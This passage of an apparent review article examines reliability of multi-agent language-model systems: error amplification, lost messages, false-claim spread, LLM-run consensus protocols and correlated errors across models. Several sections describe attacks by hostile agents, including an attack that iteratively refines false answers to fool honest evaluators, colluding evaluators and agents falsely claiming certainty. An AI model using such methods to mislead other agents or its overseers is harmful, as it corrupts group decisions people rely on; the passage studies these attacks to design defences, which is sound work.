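Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, without adding any faults. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks such as financial analysis, planning and software engineering. The study covers 260 combinations of model, task and design.

Its best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams under central coordination. These trace-level figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work resulted from coordination failures. They are not ratios of wrong answers, since the single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks and no team could fail twice as often.

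| Design | Tasks solved | Error rate relative to one agent | Trace-level amplification | Extra turns of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | none |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 58% |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 263% |
| Central orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 285% |
| Orchestrator plus peer discussion | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 515% |

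Kim and colleagues estimate the task-level factors at about 1.1 to 1.3. The factors in the third column, which are ratios of the average error rates, are even smaller. In their statistical model, trace-level amplification by itself had no significant relationship with the share of tasks solved once they accounted for other features of the teams.

The independent teams are also a poor stand-in for voting. The system joined their outputs without comparing them, so a correct majority could not overrule a mistaken agent. The 17.2 figure is therefore evidence against combining work without checking it, but it does not show that a leader is better than a vote.

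The debating teams are a closer rival to central control, because their agents exchange arguments until they reach a consensus. They solved slightly more tasks overall than orchestrated teams, but the better design depended on the task. On financial tasks, which divide naturally into parts such as regulatory news and company filings, orchestrated teams solved 63.1%, debating teams 60.9% and a single agent 34.9%. In a planning game where each step depends on the last, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, debating teams 33.2% and orchestrated teams 28.2%.

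An orchestrator seems to help agents keep track of information. The rate of errors in which an agent overlooked something already established was 8.3% with an orchestrator, 11.2% with debate and 24.1% with independent agents. But checking uses up part of the reasoning budget. Kim and colleagues gave every design the same total budget, so agents that used more of it on messages had less left for the task. This probably explains why better error control did not lead to more solved tasks.

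### Lost and damaged messages

Even if every agent works properly, a message between them may arrive late, incomplete or not at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied such faults in more than 29,000 runs covering web navigation, software engineering and office work. They compared three designs:

- In the sequential design, a planner instructs a worker, which sends its evidence to a verifier. The verifier reports to a final decision-maker.
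- The flat design has the same chain, plus a second route that carries the worker's evidence directly to the decision-maker.
- In the hierarchical design, a supervisor instructs the worker, receives its evidence, checks it and decides.

Across all the faults, the flat design completed 53.0% of its tasks, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%. None of the designs used voting, and each had one agent make the final decision. So "flat" means something different here than in the earlier study of faulty workers, where it described agents talking to each other as equals.

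The advantage came almost entirely from the second route for evidence. The next table shows, for each fault location, how much more often the flat design succeeded than the other two.

| Fault | Advantage of the flat design |
|---|---|
| Request to the worker never arrives | within 0.5 points |
| Result of the worker's action is lost or corrupted | within 0.7 points |
| Worker's evidence is corrupted on its way to the next agent | 41 to 42 points |
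| Worker's evidence is lost on its way to the next agent | 66 to 67 points |

A second route can still deliver a clean copy to the decision-maker if the fault comes after the worker has finished, but it doesn't help if the request never arrives, because the worker then produces no evidence. Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the one handoff that the flat design can bypass. The 53.0% is therefore an average over a set of faults that suited this design, and a different mix would have given a different figure.

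Zhou and colleagues also tested faults that affect more than one route, in a follow-up with 18 runs per condition. The flat design succeeded in every run when corruption affected the first handoff and later attempts to resend the evidence, but it failed in every run when the corruption also affected the direct route. Redundancy protects against a fault only if at least one route is unaffected, just as extra voters help only if they don't all make the same mistake.

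Looking again can also provide a second route to information. When agents working on website administration lost the result of an action, they could sometimes get the information from a later page. In 110 matched runs without the direct route, agents received a later table of data in 82 and succeeded in 74 of those. They failed in all 28 runs without such a table.

The other designs failed almost completely, partly because the scoring was strict. For some tasks, Zhou and colleagues required the expected evidence to reach the decision-maker as well as a correct answer. One run produced the expected answer but counted as a failure because three pieces of evidence were missing. This standard is reasonable for work that others must be able to check, but it makes the designs look less accurate than they were.

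Incomplete messages were the hardest faults to notice. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by partial content produced no immediate warning, while all of those in which the worker's evidence never arrived produced one. An agent can time out and ask again if it receives nothing, but it may mistake half a report for the whole. The second route removed many of the visible failures but few of the silent ones, so silent failures made up 51.6% of the remaining failures in the flat design and about 18% in the others.

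Switching to a different language model fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat design fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. Changing the model helped less because even a better model cannot use information that never reaches it. In a separate test with 106 failures, resending lost requests and suppressing duplicates fixed 67.9%, and checking evidence for missing parts fixed the other 32.1%, with no overlap.

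### Error spread in hubs and meshes

The position of the first faulty agent also affects how quickly others repeat its mistake. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in groups of agents and measured how many agents came to rely on it. They compared a hub, where all messages pass through a central agent, with a mesh, where agents exchange messages directly.

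Their model treats the claim like an infection. Let *sᵢ* be the probability that agent *i* currently accepts the claim, *β* the probability that one accepting agent convinces another in a single round, and *δ* the probability that an agent drops the claim. In the next round, the probability for agent *i* is

(1 − *δ*)*sᵢ* + (1 − *sᵢ*) × [1 − product of (1 − *βsⱼ*)],

where the product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already accepted the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it did not accept the claim before but at least one message now convinces it. Xie and colleagues chose the values of *β* and *δ* that best matched their experiments.

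| Network | Spread rate *β* | Recovery rate *δ* | Agents accepting the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.670 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.370 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The mesh's lower spread rate is per link, and a mesh has many more links than a hub, so the lower rate does not make it safe. Almost every agent accepted the claim in both networks, so the structure affected the speed of the spread much more than the final result.

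The next table uses the fitted rates to show why it matters where the error starts. The group has five agents, one of which is initially certain of the false claim. In the hub network, the central agent and each outer agent read each other's messages.

| Starting point | Average acceptance after one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Central agent of a hub | 74% | 91% |
| Outer agent of a hub | 33% | 65% |
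| Any agent in a mesh | 49% | 78% |

A hub slows down an error that starts with an outer agent, because the central agent has to accept the claim before the other outer agents hear it. An error that starts with the central agent reaches everyone at once. In a mesh, errors spread at a speed between these two, so a designer can't tell which network is better without knowing which agents are likely to fail. A central agent that reliably rejected false claims would stop errors from the outer agents, but the fitted hub showed no such resistance.

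These rates seem hard to reconcile with *MADBench*, in which at most 3.26% of initially correct honest debaters switched to a wrong answer. This is probably because the debaters had each answered the same question, often with their own evidence, before they saw a false answer. An agent that receives a claim as an input to its own part of a task may have no reason to question it. Having several agents work out the critical facts separately before they share anything could therefore slow the spread of false claims more than rearranging the network, as long as they don't all rely on the same faulty source.

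## Experiments with agreement protocols run by language models

In most experiments so far, a program counted the votes or one agent made the decision. A few studies instead leave the agents to agree on an answer by exchanging messages. Most of these studies still assume that some part of the system, such as the program that delivers the messages, works correctly, and their results depend heavily on which part they assume is reliable.

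### Agreeing on a number

The simplest test is the number game by Berdoz and colleagues, in which agents propose numbers and vote on when to stop. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and no agent benefits from any particular number. A simulator delivers messages and counts the votes to stop, but the agents must converge on a number themselves within 50 rounds.

Only 41.6% of 600 runs without hostile agents ended in valid consensus. The table breaks this down.

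| Runs without hostile agents | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 14B, instructions mention possible hostile agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 14B, instructions don't mention them | 75.4% |
| Groups of four, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Ordinary code could solve this version of the game in one round by having every agent announce its starting number and adopt the lowest. The models were instead told to look at what most agents were proposing and to suggest a value that would help. Leaving out the mention of hostile agents also halved the time Qwen3 14B needed to converge.

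Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to a group of eight honest copies of Qwen3 14B. Even one hostile agent greatly reduced the success rate, mostly because the groups ran out of time. This happened partly because stopping requires votes from two thirds of all agents, including the hostile ones, which can vote to continue.

| Hostile agents | Group size | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can hold out |
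|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four hostile agents, a single hesitant honest agent is enough to keep the game going. The failures with one hostile agent need another explanation, possibly the wording of the instructions. The instructions for honest agents included the line "ALL agents must propose the SAME value", although the game required this only of the honest ones. An agent that took the line literally would never vote to stop while a hostile agent kept proposing a different number.

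No procedure could have guaranteed success against hostile agents, because the final number has to be one that an honest agent started with, and nothing distinguishes a hostile agent's number from an honest agent's. But choosing one agent's number by a shared random draw would have succeeded at least 89% of the time with one hostile agent and 67% with four. Newer models would probably do better than these two small ones from 2025, but it still seems unwise to let models improvise a procedure that a few lines of code can run.

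### Choosing an answer without a leader

DecentLLMs, the leaderless system by Jo and Park, follows a fixed procedure:

1. The user sends a question to all the workers, which answer in parallel without seeing each other's answers.
2. Each worker broadcasts its answer to the evaluators. The broadcast protocol stops a faulty worker from giving different evaluators different answers.
3. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria: whether it contradicts known facts, invents facts, departs from the instructions, departs from the context, or reasons badly. Higher scores are better.
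4. The evaluators broadcast their scores, and each one computes the geometric median of the scores for every answer.
5. The answer with the highest combined score wins. All honest evaluators hold the same scores, so they send the user the same answer.

The models only write and score the answers, while code exchanges the messages and does the arithmetic. This avoids the endless discussions that occurred in the number game.

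DecentLLMs answered 71% of 100 MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Jo and Park compare this with 64% for a leader that needs two thirds of the votes and 50% for a leader that needs a majority. They didn't run either leader-driven system for this comparison. Instead, they assumed that agents approve any proposal better than their own, and gave the leader the worst answer that could still pass. With nine workers, that is the fourth-best answer under the two-thirds rule and the fifth-best under the majority rule. If every passing proposal were equally likely, the average rank of the leader's answer would be 2.5 under the two-thirds rule and 3 under the majority rule, so the real advantage of DecentLLMs is probably smaller than reported.

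The experiments also lack comparisons with a plurality vote among the workers and with an evaluator answering alone. A lone evaluator could be a strong baseline because the evaluators included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the workers were open models with at most 27 billion parameters.

Jo and Park's speed comparison also assumes a worst case, in which all the faulty agents lead first, one after another. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach consensus however many agents were faulty, while the time for the leader-driven designs rose almost in proportion to the number of faulty agents. If three of ten agents are faulty and the order is random, a group meets only 0.375 faulty leaders on average before its first honest one. The worst case is realistic if an attacker knows the order in advance and can choose which agents to compromise.

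In another test, on a single question, Jo and Park started with eight honest evaluators and added hostile ones that colluded with a faulty worker. DecentLLMs kept choosing a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators, but chose the faulty worker's answer when there were seven, still a minority of the 15. The geometric median keeps the result within a limited distance of the honest scores, but when 47% of evaluators are corrupt, the earlier bound allows a distance of about twice the spread of those scores. This can be enough to change which answer ranks first.

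The eight honest evaluators' scores varied widely, from 17 to 94 points out of 100 for one wrong answer. Another wrong answer ranked fourth, ahead of two correct ones. The faulty answer was also easy to recognise because it contained an advertisement and altered numbers.

### Attacks that fool honest evaluators

A cleverer attacker would write a false answer that honest evaluators like. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, built such an attack and tested it on DecentLLMs and several other methods. The attacker tries out false answers on its own copy of the system, has a language model explain why each one succeeded or failed, and rewrites the best ones, for up to 15 rounds.

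Each system in the test had a manager and four groups of ten agents. The manager gave parts of a task to the groups and combined their answers. Two agents in one group were hostile. The manager was always honest, so the experiment tested ways of combining answers rather than the exchange of messages between agents that distrust each other. The 500 tasks covered education, finance, healthcare, law and news.

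The next table shows how often the attack led DecentLLMs to a wrong final answer, averaged over the five fields.

| What the attacker knows | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|
| None of the items below | 50% |
| The manager's language model | 51% |
| The manager's model and the honest agents' answers | 52% |
| The manager's model and the method of combining answers | 87% |
| All three | 92% |

Knowing the method made a difference, but knowing the honest agents' answers made almost none. Three simpler attacks, in which the attacker wrote false answers without testing and improving them, succeeded in only 5% to 15% of tasks. Tests with crude attacks, such as inserted advertisements, can therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

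The geometric median protects against a minority of dishonest evaluators, so it did not help in this experiment, where the evaluators were honest but a well-written false answer could fool most of them at once. Using more evaluators would help only if they made different mistakes.

Wang and colleagues propose a method called SecMAS, which selects the answer most similar to the others without assessing quality. It uses a language model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar each pair of answers is. In a group of *m* agents with at most *f* hostile ones, an answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 answers closest to it, which is six answers when there are ten agents and *f* is two. SecMAS selects the answer with the highest score.

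Two colluders can write nearly identical answers, but five of the six answers closest to each colluder's answer must still come from honest agents, and those are unlikely to resemble it. Even when the attacker knew everything in the table above, SecMAS gave a wrong final answer in at most 2% of tasks in any field. Without an attack, SecMAS's answers were about as close to the reference answers as those of the other methods.

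SecMAS is in effect a plurality vote for free text, so it has the strengths and weaknesses of voting. If most honest agents shared a misconception, SecMAS would choose it. The test conditions suited it well, since it made no errors on the 500 tasks when there was no attack, which suggests that the eight honest agents nearly always agreed on the right answer. A vote that grouped answers by meaning might have done equally well, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

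Its mathematical guarantee is also weaker than these results. Wang and colleagues measure similarity on a scale where 1 means identical in direction and −1 means opposite. They prove that if every honest answer has a similarity above 1 − *ε* to the right answer, the chosen answer has a similarity above 1 − *C*²*ε*, where

*C* = 1 + 2√((*m* − *f* − 2)/(*m* − 2*f* − 1)).

For ten agents with two hostile ones, *C*² is about 10.2, so if the honest answers have a similarity of 0.95, the theorem guarantees a similarity of only 0.49 for the chosen answer. Without an attack, the final answers in the experiments had a similarity of about 0.78 to the reference answers. If the answers to parts of a task were no more similar than that, the theorem would guarantee nothing.

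### Confidence and the claim of six faulty agents in seven

A group could also give more weight to agents that are more confident in their answers. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this works even when six of seven agents are Byzantine, far beyond the one-third limit.

They obtain an agent's confidence in two ways. The first is to ask the agent for a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The second is to read the model's internal activity while it answers. A program averages this activity over the whole answer, compresses it to 256 numbers, and passes them to a simple classifier trained to predict whether answers are correct. The classifier was right about 84% to 85% of the time on school mathematics and 93% to 95% on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse dangerous questions but answer harmless ones that sound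 dangerous.

Each agent then switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. Finally, the system selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. An answer supported by one agent with a confidence of 0.95 therefore beats an answer supported by six agents with a confidence of 0.90.

The table shows the results when all seven agents could communicate with each other. The rows without confidence come from a preliminary experiment in which agents read each other's answers and revised their own.

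| Test | Source of confidence | Agents right at the start | Agents right at the end | Group decision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | none | 62.9% | 81.4% | 90% |
| Mathematics | stated by the agent | 70.0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| Mathematics | internal activity | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |
| XSTest | none | 27.1% | 74.3% | 80% |
| XSTest | stated by the agent | 25.7% | 30.0% | 30% |
| XSTest | internal activity | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |

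The "Byzantine" agents were weaker models. In the table's rows without confidence or with stated confidence, six copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo joined one copy of GPT-4o mini. The six copies followed every instruction and did not try to mislead anyone. On mathematics with stated confidence, 70% of the initial answers were right. Even if GPT-4o mini was always right, the six supposedly faulty agents must have been right about 65% of the time. A majority vote in such a group would be right about 88% of the time if the errors were independent, so the 90% in the table is unremarkable. On XSTest, the group did much worse with stated confidence than without it.

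Internal activity gave far better results, but the problem was easier than it appears from the numbers. Zheng and colleagues used ten questions per test, chosen to separate a stronger model (Llama 3.1 8B) from a weaker one (Llama 3 8B). Six copies of the weaker model with the same settings and little randomness probably gave nearly identical answers, so the classifier would have had to choose between only two answers to each question, one right and one wrong. The results are useful evidence that a model's mistakes can be detected from its internal activity, but they provide little evidence about hostile agents.

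The network also limited how far the right answer could spread. In a chain, only three of the seven agents ended up with it, as would happen if the strong agent convinced only its two neighbours. The group decision still counted as correct in every round because, in the final step, a trusted program compared the confidence of all seven agents. Without that program, most agents in the chain would have acted on a wrong answer.

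These results are consistent with the one-third limit, which applies to agents that may lie and send different messages to different agents. All seven agents in these experiments were honest by that standard, although six were often mistaken. A group can find the right answer even when most of its agents are mistaken if it has another way to recognise that answer, such as a good classifier.

A hostile agent could claim to be certain. Internal activity is harder to fake, but only if someone trustworthy runs all the models and reads their activity directly, because an agent that belongs to another organisation could send invented data. The false answers may also be convincing. Wang and colleagues attacked existing methods that included both kinds of confidence weighting, and the success rate against those methods reached 100% in some settings.

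### Filtering neighbours' answers

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens when a hostile agent reports a confidence of 1.0. They also propose an alternative called Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents ignore what others claim about their own reliability. It has no leader and no central counter. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1, then repeats four steps:

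1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours in the network.
2. It scores each neighbour's answer with its own language model.
3. It looks at the answers that scored lower than its own and discards up to *F* of them, starting with the lowest. *F* is the number of unreliable neighbours that the designer wants each agent to withstand.
4. It rereads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

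The filter relies on a counting argument. Suppose a reliable agent discards *F* answers but keeps another that also scored below its own. At most *F* of its neighbours are unreliable, so at least one of these *F* + 1 answers came from a reliable neighbour. The answer it kept therefore scores at least as high as some reliable neighbour's answer.

Discarding answers could also split the group. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be (*F* + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two non-overlapping sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that set. Information can then still spread from at least one agent to all the others after every agent has ignored *F* neighbours.

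A fully connected group of seven agents meets this condition for *F* = 3. The smaller of any two non-overlapping sets has at most three members, so each member has at least four neighbours outside the set. Six agents are too few because they can split into two sets of three, where each agent has only three neighbours outside its own set. A chain of agents fails even for *F* = 1 because discarding one neighbour's answer can stop information from passing along the chain.

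The guarantee holds with three unreliable agents out of seven, which is more than one third, but it is weaker than those of the classical protocols. It ensures that bad answers can't displace all the good ones and that the network stays connected, but not that the agents reach the same answer or that their scores are accurate.

The experiments used four strong agents and three unreliable ones, and ran for six rounds. The table shows the accuracy of the strong agents before and after they communicated in a fully connected group. In most tests, two of the unreliable agents were honest but weak and one was hostile. In the last row, all three were hostile.

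| Test | Strong model | Confidence weighting | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3 4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 4B Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

These results support the objection to self-reported confidence. With one liar in the group, the strong agents' accuracy fell by about a third on the two MATH tests and by much more on the commonsense questions. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it fell to zero. Confidence weighting raised the weak agents' accuracy on MATH from 23% to 49%, but only by bringing all the agents to about the same mediocre level.

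Self-Anchored Consensus mostly preserved the strong agents' initial accuracy, improving it in only one of the five rows. It required 91 calls per question, because each of the seven agents made one call to answer and two more in each of six rounds. On HMMT, another mathematics competition, the four strong agents had solved every problem before they communicated. A plurality vote on those first answers would have been 100% accurate, because four of seven votes always win. Discussion reduced accuracy to 93%. Voting does require a trusted counter or a protocol that gives everyone the same ballots, but where either is available, this experiment gives no reason to replace voting with Self-Anchored Consensus.

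The comparison also favours Self-Anchored Consensus because the attack targets only confidence weighting. The hostile agents repeated answers from a weaker model and claimed to be certain of them. Confidence weighting uses that claimed certainty without checking it. Self-Anchored Consensus does not use it, so for that method the hostile agents are no worse than a few extra weak agents. When Lee and colleagues varied how many of the three unreliable agents were hostile, a majority of the honest agents was still right on 83% to 97% of 30 problems, but the hostile agents used the same attack.

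Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well agents judge answers. An overconfident agent may give low scores to correct neighbours, discard their answers and remain wrong. The experiments also cover only groups of seven or nine agents, with one kind of hostile behaviour and no tool use. Larger values of *F* require denser networks, so each agent has more text to read.

A harder test would use false answers written to earn high scores, as in the attack by Wang and colleagues. The filter never discards an answer that scores higher than the agent's own, so a convincing enough false answer would pass it every round.

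## Measurements of shared errors and of errors that spread

Many calculations in earlier sections assumed that agents err independently. Experiments have repeatedly contradicted this, both for programs that people wrote separately and for language models from competing companies. Agents may share an error because they have the same misconception or because one copies another's mistake.

### The effective number of voters

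To measure shared errors, record a 1 each time an agent is wrong and a 0 each time it is right. The error correlation *r* of two agents is the ordinary statistical correlation between their records. If the agents are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they are both wrong with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two agents that are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong 4% of the time if their errors are independent (*r* = 0), 12% if the correlation *r* between their errors is 0.5, and 20% if *r* is 1.

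Now take the share of *n* agents that are wrong on a question, which is the average of their records. If each record has variance *σ*² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of this average is *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With independent errors it would be *σ*²/*n*. The group therefore averages out its errors only as well as a smaller group of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent agents. This is the effective number of voters. Nine agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9/5 = 1.8 independent ones.

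| Error correlation | 3 agents | 9 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit (1/*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Adding copies of one model often helps little because a vote can correct their random slips but not the misconceptions they share. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of Qwen2.5 7B vote. Voting raised accuracy from a single copy's 81% to 99% on arithmetic, but only from 78.7% to 79.4% on medical exam questions. If the copies' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored at least 93% on the medical questions.

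The formula is only an approximation for votes, because the result of a vote depends on more than the variance of an average. For example, suppose two groups of nine agents choose between two options. In both groups, each agent is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, which gives 1.8 effective voters. In the first group, all the agents copy the same source on half of the questions and err independently on the rest, and a majority vote is right 89% of the time. In the second group, the agents are always right on two thirds of the questions, but each is independently wrong 60% of the time on the remaining third. The majority vote is then right 76% of the time, which is worse than a single agent. A designer should therefore also test the vote itself on questions with known answers.

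### Separately written programs

N-version programming applies the idea of triple modular redundancy to software. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

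Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Many of the shared faults came from subtle points of geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so contact between classmates is an unlikely explanation.

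Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the students in the experiment had used a casual development process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed out that their own experiments had rarely found identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that two different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. Their reply is one side's account, but it cites strong support from a NASA study of 20 programs. That study, whose team included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

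Voting greatly reduced failures in the experiment. An average program failed about 700 times per million tests, according to the figures in the reply, while a majority vote of three failed about 40 times. The vote would have failed only about once if failures had been independent, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate about 40-fold. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires. At a target rate of one failure per billion hours, for example, observing a single failure would take over 100,000 years of running time.

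In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Most of the shared failures seem to have come from one mistake, in which programs in all three languages used the wrong circle to test whether three points fit inside a given radius.

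Voting again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three. A single bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the average would have been about 173. Voting was good at overruling one unusually bad program but much less effective against the mistake that many programs shared.

### Language models with the same wrong answers

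*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Part of the gap exists because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but errors shared for this reason harm a vote as much as errors shared for any other reason.

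More accurate models shared more of their errors. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the first leaderboard, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 percentage points more often when both are wrong than two average models do. Coming from the same company adds only about two points. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a vote among them may correct a smaller share of them.

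Studies from 2026 found the same problem in newer models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as right if most of 100 people had given it, and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible answers.

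The vote can also be clearly worse than the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly. The comparison favors the single leader, though, because the best model was chosen after the answers were graded.

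Correlation affects numerical estimates too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. By the formula above, averaging all three is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts. The paper cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

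### Mixing models from different developers

Using models from several developers lowers the correlation between errors, but usually not by much. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine developers on a general question set and on the harder MMLU-Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for products in online shops. The last column of the table shows how many independent voters nine agents are equivalent to at each correlation.

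| Task | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Value of nine agents, within / across |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.7 / 1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.1 / 2.2 |
| Product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.7 / 2.4 |

Voting can improve reliability even when the effective number of voters is small. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent voters, yet the panel was more reliable than any single judge.

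Estimates based on pairwise correlations can also be too low for how often every model is wrong. When Chen gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems. On this problem set, neither a vote nor a leader that picks one of the proposed answers could have scored above 94.8%, and a leader could have done better only by producing a new answer.

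Whether two models come from the same developer is a crude guide to how differently they behave. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) propose a more direct test that doesn't require questions with known answers. They collect two models' responses to the same ordinary prompts and compress them with a file-compression program, separately and together. The more the responses have in common, the smaller the combined file is relative to the separate files. They then correct for length and character frequency.

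Among 38 models, pairs that differed more on the compression measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers. Groups of five models chosen for high diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong majority votes than equally capable groups, a modest gain that doesn't require a larger group. Differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict fewer shared errors once the compression measure was held constant.

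### Discussion before the vote

Even agents that start out independent become less independent when they read each other's answers. Choi and colleagues describe this with a mathematical model. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

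Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers in the first round are right. Each agent adds these answers to its weights, which become 6 and 4 on average, still 60%. A process whose expected next value equals its current one is called a martingale. Discussion can move the group towards or away from the right answer, but on average it leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged.

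However, the majority vote becomes less accurate because all the agents have updated on the same five answers. In this example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before discussion and 66.7% of the time after one round, even though each agent is as accurate as before.

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of two models on seven benchmarks. In the centralised version, one agent combined the others' responses and wrote the updated answer each round.

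| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate among equals, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate among equals, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting without discussion had the highest average for both models, and the central agent did worse than a single agent working alone. Qwen's loss from debate depends heavily on the arithmetic benchmark, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%.

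The martingale argument leaves out the reasoning behind each agent's vote. If agents can recognise a sound argument, discussion should raise their accuracy, as it did when the agents in *The Consensus Trap* took turns writing one text. Choi and colleagues also found exceptions. When they gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting. A cautious design records a vote before any discussion, so that the group can see whether the discussion changed the result.

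### Cheating that spreads

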